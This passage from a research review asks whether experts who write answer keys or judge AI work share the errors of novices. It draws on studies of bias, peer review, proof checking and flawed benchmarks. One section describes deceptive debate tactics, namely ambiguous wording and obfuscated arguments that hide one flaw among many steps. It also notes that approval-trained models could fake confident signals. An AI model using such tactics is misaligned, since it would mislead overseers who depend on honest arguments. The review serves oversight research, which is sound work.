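Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave some participants a compulsory delay and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers who called themselves experts on these questions were just as susceptible. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) tested five biases in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Some affected expert ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople.

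Experiments like these can reveal an error without an answer key. If the same person would give a different verdict after reading the cases in another order, at least one verdict depends on something irrelevant. In an oversight experiment where novices and experts all read a model's arguments in one fixed order, that order could bias both groups in the same direction. Researchers can randomize the order for each reader so that the effect largely averages out.

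Numbers can bias judgements in the same way. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and threw two dice that were loaded to total either three or nine. They wrote down the total as the number of months the prosecutor was demanding, then chose a sentence themselves. Those who had thrown a three gave 5.3 months on average, and those who had thrown a nine gave 7.8.

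It is uncertain how far this result carries over to other settings. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) asked a large group of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price they could see was random. That price had no detectable effect on how much they later asked for the wine. The participants were not lawyers and were valuing something for themselves, so the study doesn't refute the dice experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that arbitrary numbers always influence people's judgments.

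Numbers that look relevant are probably more dangerous. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 American magistrate judges. The judges set damages for a badly injured man, but some first had to rule on a baseless motion that implied his claim was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded 29% less on average than the others. Judges were slightly less susceptible than laypeople and other experts to two of the five biases tested. In a live review of an AI model's work, the model's own answer is the number most likely to sway the expert.

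### When does expert intuition deserve trust?

Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistakes like these. Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses and others who often make good decisions quickly. The two worked together to find out why their impressions of experts differed so much, and they ended up mostly agreeing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that expert intuition deserves trust when the surroundings are regular enough to offer reliable clues and the expert has had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while long-range political forecasting meets neither. An expert's confidence does not show whether the conditions hold.

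These conditions help to explain the doctors' estimates. A doctor who gives antibiotics to a man with no infection will probably find him well a week later and may take this as confirmation. A doctor who sends women for further tests after a mammogram may never count how many of them turn out to have cancer. Medical studies have measured the regularities, but everyday practice does not make them easy to learn.

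Quick feedback seems to reduce at least one bias. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, John List (2003) gave visitors at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, because the collectibles were assigned at random. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary visitors did, which suggests that people grow attached to whatever they have been given. Close to half of the professional dealers, who trade all the time and soon find out whether they have traded well, accepted the swap.

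Kahneman and Klein also point out that the same professional can have sound intuitions about some parts of a job and poor ones about others. An expert's good record on most questions is therefore weak evidence about the few questions on which practice never corrected them. The same applies to someone who scores the work of AI models. If nobody independently checks their verdicts, even years of scoring give them no feedback on shared errors.

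### Which errors survive careful thought?

UK AISI lists among its open questions whether giving human raters more time to reflect would improve the training of AI models, even though they would then produce fewer judgements. The answer probably depends on the kind of error. Extra time should help with mistakes that come from haste, such as hesitating over whether a plant is alive or accepting that the sun shines for the benefit of plants. An expert who writes an answer key at a desk will make few of these. Many of the physicists' mistakes in the scanner probably came from haste too. More time may not correct some of the others, since Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicists and chemists still held many of the ideas about heat that are common among middle-school students.

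More time helps much less with the positive-test error. Practitioners in the survey by Morgan and colleagues made it without a strict deadline, and some could return the form by post. Misreadings of statistical significance also turned up in ordinary questionnaires, and the philosophers' judgements still depended on order and wording after a forced delay. In cases like these, people may never notice a reason to doubt their first answer. When Lakhlifi and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their answer to the positive-test problem from 0 to 100, the median was 80, although 85% of the answers were wrong.

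Confidence is still somewhat informative. On the questions about vaccines and statistical significance, the same clinicians had a median confidence of 88 when they were right and 67 when they were wrong. A researcher could ask experts how sure they are of each answer and have the doubtful answers reviewed. That would catch some errors but miss those that experts make with full confidence.

The errors that remain after reflection also need different remedies. Anyone who thinks to do the calculation can solve the positive-test problem, and a computer can do it for them. Estimates of how common a disease is among a certain kind of patient have to come from data. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting that the expert's answer needs checking.

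These failure rates do not show how often answer keys are wrong, because psychologists choose questions that they expect people to fail, and a typical exam contains few such questions. The experiments can also undercount misconceptions, since they cannot detect any that the psychologists share with their participants.

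## Are experts taken in by the same bad arguments?

The doctors who misjudged a positive test already held their mistaken idea when researchers questioned them. An expert who reviews someone else's work can also go wrong without any false belief about the subject, if the argument makes a wrong conclusion look right. The argument's writer has some control over this kind of mistake, which is mainly a danger in live review.

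Researchers can count such mistakes only if they know where the arguments are flawed, so they usually plant the flaws themselves or pick arguments with flaws that somebody has already found.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals send papers to outside specialists, called peer reviewers, who look for mistakes and advise the editors on whether to publish. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing at least two-thirds each time.

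The reviewers caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject one. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

These figures measure how many errors reviewers catch, not how often they approve bad papers. A reviewer who has found three serious errors has enough reason to reject a paper and may stop looking. But missed errors matter more when a reviewer has to certify that work is sound, as an expert who scores an oversight experiment does.

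Adding reviewers helps if they miss different errors. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers would together find between five and six of the nine. But some errors were much easier to find than others, so three reviewers would probably find fewer. The errors they all missed would mostly be the hard ones.

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and found that both kinds of training had only slight effects. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

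Schroter and colleagues did not give the papers to laypeople, so nobody knows whether novices would have missed the same errors. Novices would probably have missed nearly all of them, since someone who doesn't know why trials randomize patients is unlikely to notice that one did it badly. If so, novices would have shared most of the specialists' mistakes.

### Flawed proofs

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) reports an experiment with 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Each person read six short arguments, with no time limit, and said whether each was a valid proof. Three contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

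| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 (disputed) | 7 | 11 |
| 3 (disputed) | 5 | 4 |
| 5 (disputed) | 6 | 11 |

Argument 4 was supposed to show that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 3, so is the number. Its first step is to write the number as 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion. Most of the students accepted it anyway. Argument 6, about prime numbers, relies on the statement that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 21 is a counterexample, because its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3.

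The mathematicians read the arguments differently from the students, though they did not take significantly longer. Inglis and Alcock tracked both groups' eye movements and found that the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were checking whether each line followed from the one before.

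The students accepted a clearly flawed argument 28 times out of 54, and the mathematicians never did. In a sandwiching experiment with these three items, all the students' mistakes would have been gap errors, and the expert would have caught them. But there were only twelve mathematicians. If one mathematician in ten would accept a particular flawed proof, a group of twelve would still all reject it 28% of the time.

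The arguments were also only a few lines long, and specialists can more easily overlook a mistake in a longer proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw.

#### Mistakes or different standards?

On each of the disputed arguments, two mathematicians picked at random from the twelve would have agreed less than half the time. Argument 3 shows why. It goes straight from the fact that *n* × *n* is a multiple of 3 to the conclusion that *n* is too. This step is correct because 3 is prime, but that reason is left out, and the step is nearly all there is to prove. A reader who fills in the reason may call the proof valid, while another may say it proves nothing.

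Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, examined such disagreements with a larger group. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one proof in undergraduate calculus, and their verdicts differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it. The researchers then showed an objection from other mathematicians to those who had accepted the proof, and most still accepted it.

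If the first group had only overlooked the problem, many should have changed their minds when they saw it. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Some participants may just have been reluctant to back down, but differing standards would also explain why pure and applied mathematicians tended to reach different judgments.

Later work suggests that such splits occur only in unusual cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus that the more typical proofs were valid. They also knew that many of their colleagues might disagree with them about the unusual ones.

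When experts apply different standards, an oversight score depends on which expert wrote the answer key. A researcher can discover this by asking a second expert to write one too.

#### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Novices can also reject a flawed argument without having found the flaw. Weber (2008) describes an earlier experiment in which thirteen mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. If only the verdicts had been recorded, all six would have been counted as correct, even though the other four might well have accepted another flawed proof.

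Experts' verdicts can also depend on who they think wrote the argument. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that the researchers attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. They evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the attribution. This is a small interview study, but it gives oversight researchers a reason to hide from expert reviewers whether a person or a model wrote the work.

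### Meaningless equations and brain scans

Some features make an argument more impressive without changing its logic. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job prospects.

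Each participant saw one of the two abstracts with an extra sentence at the end. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to these effects or to the equation's symbols.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
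| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as susceptible as people who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience of research gave no protection. Training in mathematics may have helped, although Eriksson points out that people with scientific degrees differ from the rest in other ways too. Probably few of the participants were specialists in either topic, and 88% had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so they were closer to the educated novices in a sandwiching experiment than to its experts.

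Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) had already compared novices and specialists in a similar experiment. They gave people good and empty explanations of findings from psychology, and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of each. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining the point of view of someone who lacks their knowledge. The empty one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. The irrelevant neuroscience was a remark that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe.

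The brain scans made empty explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. The experts even rated good explanations lower when they came with irrelevant neuroscience. A researcher who used these experts as scorers would therefore have caught a mistake that novices tend to make.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, repeated the test online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a university post in neuroscience or a related field. Again, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But the experts were not significantly better than anyone else at telling good explanations from empty ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants as a whole rated good explanations 0.89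 on average and empty ones 0.20. Some experts rated an empty explanation 2 or 3.

Expertise may still help people spot empty explanations. Väth and colleagues recruited fewer than the 1,000 participants they had hoped for, and only 84 had a doctorate or a more senior position in the field, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also cite a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues in which experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap.

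Such decoration also seems to have little effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience has only a mild effect on laypeople. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested whether chemistry jargon similarly makes biology explanations more appealing, and found no such effect in three preregistered experiments. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought, or may be changing over time.

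Where the effect occurs, it matters which field the irrelevant technical material comes from. The neuroscientists could see that the brain scans explained nothing, and people with scientific degrees were unimpressed by the equation. A medical expert who reviews a model's work may also have to follow a statistical argument or computer code, and may know little more about these than the novice does.

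### Arguments that hide their own flaw

Adding an irrelevant equation to an argument is a crude trick. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts in the second half of 2019. The team tested debates in which people rather than models argued for opposite answers before a human judge. UK AISI lists ambiguous language and what researchers call obfuscated arguments as two tactics that emerged from OpenAI's studies and could let a dishonest debater win.

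Ambiguity misleads people when a word changes meaning between one step of an argument and the next. Suppose a debater wants to show that doctors should prescribe a certain drug for back pain.

1. Doctors should prescribe a safe drug that brings a significant improvement.
2. In a large trial, this safe drug brought a significant improvement.

If questioned by the judge, the debater defends step 1 by saying that "significant" means large enough for patients to notice, and step 2 by saying that it means statistically significant and citing the trial. Each step is true under the definition the debater gives for it, but the conclusion does not follow, because a large trial can detect an improvement too small for any patient to feel. A judge who examines only one of the steps will not notice that the meaning has changed.

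An expert who knows both meanings of a word and reads both steps should notice when an argument switches between them. Expertise helps less if specialists themselves use the word loosely. Many of the researchers in the surveys on statistical significance misread statistically significant results, although those surveys did not test this particular confusion. The OpenAI team added a form of cross-examination to make debaters commit to one meaning.

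An obfuscated argument can be made entirely in clear words. Suppose a debater claims that an old bridge can carry a 60-tonne lorry and supports this with 128 calculations, one for each part of the bridge. One calculation contains a subtle mistake that the argument depends on. The opponent, an engineer who has seen many such bridges, is sure that this one would collapse but cannot tell which calculation is wrong.

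The judge doesn't have time to check all 128 calculations, so in each round the opponent says which half of the remaining ones contains the mistake. After seven rounds, one calculation is left for the judge to check. An opponent who knew where the mistake was would always lead the judge to it, but one who has to guess will reach it, on average, once in 128 debates. In the other 127, the judge will find a correct calculation and probably side with the dishonest debater. If the judge instead checked ten calculations chosen at random, they would find the mistake only about 8% of the time.

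If the judge distrusted every long argument that a single mistake would invalidate, the judge would also distrust a correct calculation for a sound bridge. That calculation would be just as long, and a dishonest opponent could also insist that it must contain a mistake somewhere, so the judge would see much the same debate in both cases. The engineer might be able to tell the two cases apart from experience, but that experience comes from having seen many bridges and is hard to turn into steps that someone else can check.

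The OpenAI team found that debaters could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Each debater knew enough physics to be sure that the conclusion was wrong, but that did not mean they could find the flaw in the argument.

The effect on an oversight experiment depends on how the experts score it. Experts who have already settled the right answer will mark a judge wrong for accepting an obfuscated argument for a wrong one. But if the experts have to work out the answer from the argument itself, they are in the judge's position and may accept it too. When the team reported the problem, it had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so the trials did not measure how often experts would also have been fooled. Researchers have since designed debate protocols meant to defeat obfuscation.

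### Specialists who grade AI-written work

Planted errors and student proofs are at best a rough guide to how experts handle a language model's output, which may be longer and more polished. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *FindTheFlaws* that checking AI solutions is often difficult even for specialists. They assembled five sets of questions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, each with correct and flawed solutions. Experts marked what was wrong with the flawed ones. A model had introduced some of these flaws at the researchers' request, and experts had reviewed and sometimes rewritten them.

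Researchers can use the annotations to check whether someone who rejects a solution has found the real problem, which most of the students with the flawed proof failed to do. They could also give the same solutions to novices and to specialists who have not seen the annotations, and count the flaws that both groups miss. Inglis and Alcock made that comparison for six short mathematical arguments, but it would be more informative for AI-written medical advice or code.

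Such a study could record which features are more common in the solutions that reviewers accept. *FindTheFlaws* suggests that judges who are unsure of the answer may rely on shortcuts, such as favouring text that reads fluently or agrees with what they already think. UK AISI notes that people can partly judge how far to trust a human expert by tone, confidence and crispness, even in a field they do not know, and asks whether AI models give similar signals. A model trained to win approval could learn to produce those signals whether or not its answer was right. Reviewers might also be impressed by length.

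Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to grade instead. *QEDBench* (2026) tested this on upper-undergraduate and early graduate proofs, and found that the usual ways of using a model as a judge are systematically unreliable at that level. So for now, a model's grades are a poor substitute for an independent check on the experts.

Feldman and Karbasi (2025) used still harder mathematics in *Gödel Test*. They gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, five simple but unsolved problems in combinatorial optimization, the study of how to find the best choice among many combinations. For each problem, they gave the model one or two papers that had inspired the problem, but not the result they expected. They then went through the model's reasoning in detail themselves.

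GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems. It failed on the fourth, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind but analyzed it incorrectly. Five problems are far too few to estimate an error rate, and because the two specialists were the only graders, the test couldn't show whether a novice would have accepted the same faulty steps.

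On one of the three easier problems, GPT-5 derived a different guarantee from the one the specialists had conjectured. They read its argument and found that its guarantee was valid and their conjecture was false. If they had only compared its final result with an answer key containing their conjecture, they would have marked the model wrong.

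## How common are shared errors where the truth can be checked?

An expert and a novice can share an error only on a question that the expert gets wrong, so the rate of shared errors cannot exceed the expert's error rate. Measuring even this upper limit requires checking the answers without relying on the same kind of expert, which is possible in some subjects. Auditors can look up the source of an exam question or redo its calculation. A program that plays Go better than any person can estimate which move was stronger, and a proof checker can test every step of a proof. Error rates measured in these ways range from a few per cent to more than 40%, partly because "wrong" can mean anything from a copying slip to a belief that a whole profession held.

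### Errors in expert-written answer keys

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck part of MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in the first sandwiching trial. The experts took 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9% of them. Adjusted for the subjects' different sizes, the estimate for the whole collection is 6.49%. A fault could be an unclear question, unclear options, no right option, several right options, or a key that marks the wrong one. For example, one key marked sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about a third of the sample had the wrong answer marked.

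Few of the virology faults look like misconceptions. Many of the questions are easy, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers were garbled when they were copied from a textbook into the dataset. Some chemistry questions that ran over several lines lost their last option in a similar way. Novices have no particular reason to choose an option that was marked correct through a copying error, so these errors mostly cause novices' correct answers to be marked wrong. The experts traced questions to their original source where they could, which is a good way to catch copying errors but does not catch mistakes in the textbook.

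In the first trial, the novices' combined vote reached the highest confidence on 84 MMLU questions, and about 17 of those answers were wrong according to the key. At the average fault rate, five or six of the 84 questions would be faulty. These faults may therefore explain some of the confident "errors", but probably not most of them.

A model can give the same wrong answer as the answer key without reaching it through the same mistake. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models agreed with the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, perhaps because they had memorised the answers from their training data. A novice who trusted such a model would also be marked correct when the key was wrong.

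#### Questions that models failed

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, but they later had students from top American universities solve a sample of 200 questions. The students, the organisers and the question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised similar questions and repeated the exercise on another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%.

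In biology, chemistry and health the rate was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count against a question. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, had earlier found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the text-only answers in biology and chemistry. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, but people have made only five atoms of it, and in theory it would be a solid.

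These rates are high partly because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 stumped the models. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and just 3% of them, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key. If the models almost never gave the same wrong answer as the key, nearly all 2,100 would be accepted and make up about 16% of the 13,000. As with the positive medical test, a small error rate overall becomes a large one among the selected cases.

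The same filter removed shared errors, because when the models made the same mistake as a question's author, the software counted their answer as correct and rejected the question. So the exam probably contains many mistakes by experts but very few that the models of the time shared. Nobody ran a similar filter on novices, so they could share more of the experts' mistakes.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. Many revisions concerned only formatting or the accompanying explanation, so not all of the 1,832 revised or undecided questions had wrong answers. Among those 1,832, 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers were invalid.

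In one of the corrected questions, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task is to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, because the method compares two probabilities that are identical in theory. The question's author applied a true fact about hardware to a question about theory. A novice would not make this sort of mistake unaided.

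The recheck also gives a rough upper limit on how often later models shared the exam's errors. On questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, seven models matched the original key 8% to 20% of the time and the corrected key 43% to 52% of the time. Some of the matches with the original key were correct answers to questions where only the wording had changed, so the models shared the key's mistakes on at most 8% to 20% of these questions, depending on the model. The check was not fully independent, because specialists at Alibaba made the final decisions and had seen the models' answers.

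#### Reviewers who miss the author's mistake

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write for Epoch AI, a research group. A computer scores each answer by comparing it with the one given by the problem's author. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later assumed an error rate of 10% as a precaution, when it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems.

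Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

The reviews may have applied different standards, and an error can lie in a problem's wording or scoring program as well as in the answer. Still, if the rate in 2024 was close to 42%, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A reviewer who reads the author's solution without redoing the work can easily accept its mistakes, even with no prior misconception about the subject.

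Software tests can be faulty answer keys too. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix problems in real programs and then runs hidden tests on the result. Three engineers reviewed each of its 500 tasks before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full set is flawed. Many of the tests rejected correct work. One task, for example, could be passed only by giving a function a particular name that the task description never mentioned.

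Such faults make scores too low, whereas shared errors make them too high. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set it had recommended as a replacement, it also found faults that could raise scores. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a human researcher put the figure at 27.4%. In some tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. That was the engineers' most common verdict on 9.4% of all tasks, and the figure in the agents' review was 4.1%. An incomplete fix that passes may omit the same case that the test's author forgot. The audit does not give the number of incomplete fixes that passed, so the 9.4% and 4.1% figures count opportunities for shared errors.

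Audits that start from a model's failures are likely to miss shared errors. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had trouble with, and Zhai and colleagues treated strong disagreement between models and the answer key as a warning sign. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its answer is marked correct and nobody has a reason to check it again. Gema and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions at random.

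### Moves and proofs that machines can check

Every move can be checked in chess endgames with only a few pieces left, because computers have calculated the outcome of best play from each position and stored it in databases called tablebases. A move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. By this standard, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), amateurs make many errors in these positions and even the best players in the world make a non-trivial number. Chess textbooks give endgames a lot of attention, so neglect of the subject does not explain the experts' mistakes.

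Nobody can calculate perfect play for the whole of Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, so the best available standard is a program that beats every human. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used one called KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They estimated the quality of each move by comparing chances of winning across 58 billion alternative positions in total. They found that quality changed comparatively little in the 66 years before 2016. It improved substantially after the program AlphaGo beat a leading professional that year and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

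Professional Go players get quick feedback, since every game soon produces a winner and a loser, but the result only measures them against their opponents. A bad habit that every professional has puts none of them at a disadvantage. Experts who check their answers against one another's are in much the same position.

Experts and novices shared some of these errors because professionals taught them to everyone else. For decades, teachers told beginners not to invade a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because they thought it gave the opponent too much strength in the rest of the board. In 2010, almost any expert would have agreed with an amateur who rejected the move. AlphaGo's successors later played it often, and professionals now play it regularly.

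However, the Go study measures a trend in the quality of play, not the share of moves that were wrong, and it covers only professionals. KataGo also makes mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by exploiting a blind spot. Players who had learned from programs similar to KataGo could have picked up those programs' mistakes, and KataGo would have scored the change in their play as an improvement.

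Some evidence suggests that such programs do measure how well people play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared nearly a million moves by winning and losing players with an AI program's assessment. The average gap between the human's move and the program's was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference per move is small, but each player makes about 75 moves in the part of the game studied.

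#### Formal proofs

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project to verify the whole argument with proof checkers. It finished in 2014 and confirmed the theorem, although the original text had needed corrections.

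Peter Scholze asked for a similar check in 2020 because he was not completely sure of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen and suspected that few people had read the proof closely. Volunteers completed the check in 2022, and the theorem was correct. In both cases the experts' confidence in the conclusion was justified.

Even in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, an error can take years to be recognized. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, recalled in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) that a theorem he had published with a colleague in 1989 was false. Another mathematician posted an argument against it in 1998 but could not say which step of the proof was wrong. Voevodsky did not accept the mistake until 2013, and experiences like this led him to promote proof checkers.

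These cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because mathematicians usually choose to formalise proofs they consider important or doubtful. An estimate would require formalising a random sample of published proofs. Even then, people would have to judge whether each formal statement has the same meaning as the original theorem.

### Beliefs held across a field

Experts across a discipline can also share an error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether despite a lack of supporting evidence, and that other fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent great effort on unproductive hypotheses.

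Someone in 1880 who had never studied physics did not believe in the aether, and would have had to learn about it from a physicist or a book. In such cases, novices come to share the experts' error by learning it from them or their books.

An unproved conjecture is a different case, even if most specialists expect it to be true. Mathematicians and computer scientists who rely on one typically claim only that their results hold if the conjecture is true. A specialist writing an answer key might well refuse to mark the conjecture as correct.

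Sometimes almost the only evidence for a conjecture is that many clever people have tried and failed to refute it. Experts rely on the same kind of evidence when they approve a model's long argument because none of them can find a flaw.

History does not provide a rate either, because people remember the expert beliefs that were disproved and nobody has a list of all the testable ones that turned out to be true.

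### Do novices and experts make the same mistake more often than chance?

Most of these figures concern experts alone. Software engineering offers a closer look at coinciding mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make critical systems safe by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. This works well if the programs fail on different occasions. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

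Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times as many as unrelated failures would have produced. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had independently made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Other programs had unrelated faults that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

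Knight and Leveson checked the outputs of the 27 programs against another program they trusted, so they would have missed any mistake it shared with all 27. They also counted programs as failing together if they failed on the same case, even when their wrong outputs differed. This matters for oversight because only a matching wrong answer raises the score.

A researcher with an independent check can separate the two. Suppose the check gives the correct answers to 1,000 four-option questions. The expert gets 60 wrong, as in the earlier example, and novices working with a model get 200 wrong. The result in the last column is invented.

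| Questions out of 1,000 | Expected if mistakes are unrelated | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 12 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same option | 4 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different options | 8 | 6 |

If the mistakes were unrelated, the novices would also miss a fifth of the 60 questions the expert missed, which is 12. Each question has three wrong options, so they would choose the same one as the expert on a third of those 12, or 4.

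The 30 joint mistakes are more than expected, but that may only mean that some questions are hard for everyone. A fairer test is how often both people chose the same wrong option in those 30 cases. If people who don't know the answer choose at random among the three wrong options, about 10 of the 30 pairs should match, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Here 24 match, which is too many to attribute to chance. The real chance rate could be higher than a third, since some options are so implausible that nobody picks them. But 24 is still well above the 15 or so matches expected if one of the three wrong options was always like that.

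Even so, this invented group's measured accuracy would be 79.4%, slightly below its true accuracy of 80%. Its 24 shared errors add 2.4 percentage points, but on 30 other questions it was right and the expert was wrong, which takes away 3 points. Mistakes can therefore coincide far more often than chance would predict without inflating the total score. The shared errors would still be recorded as correct answers, and a model could learn from them if developers used the verdicts for training.

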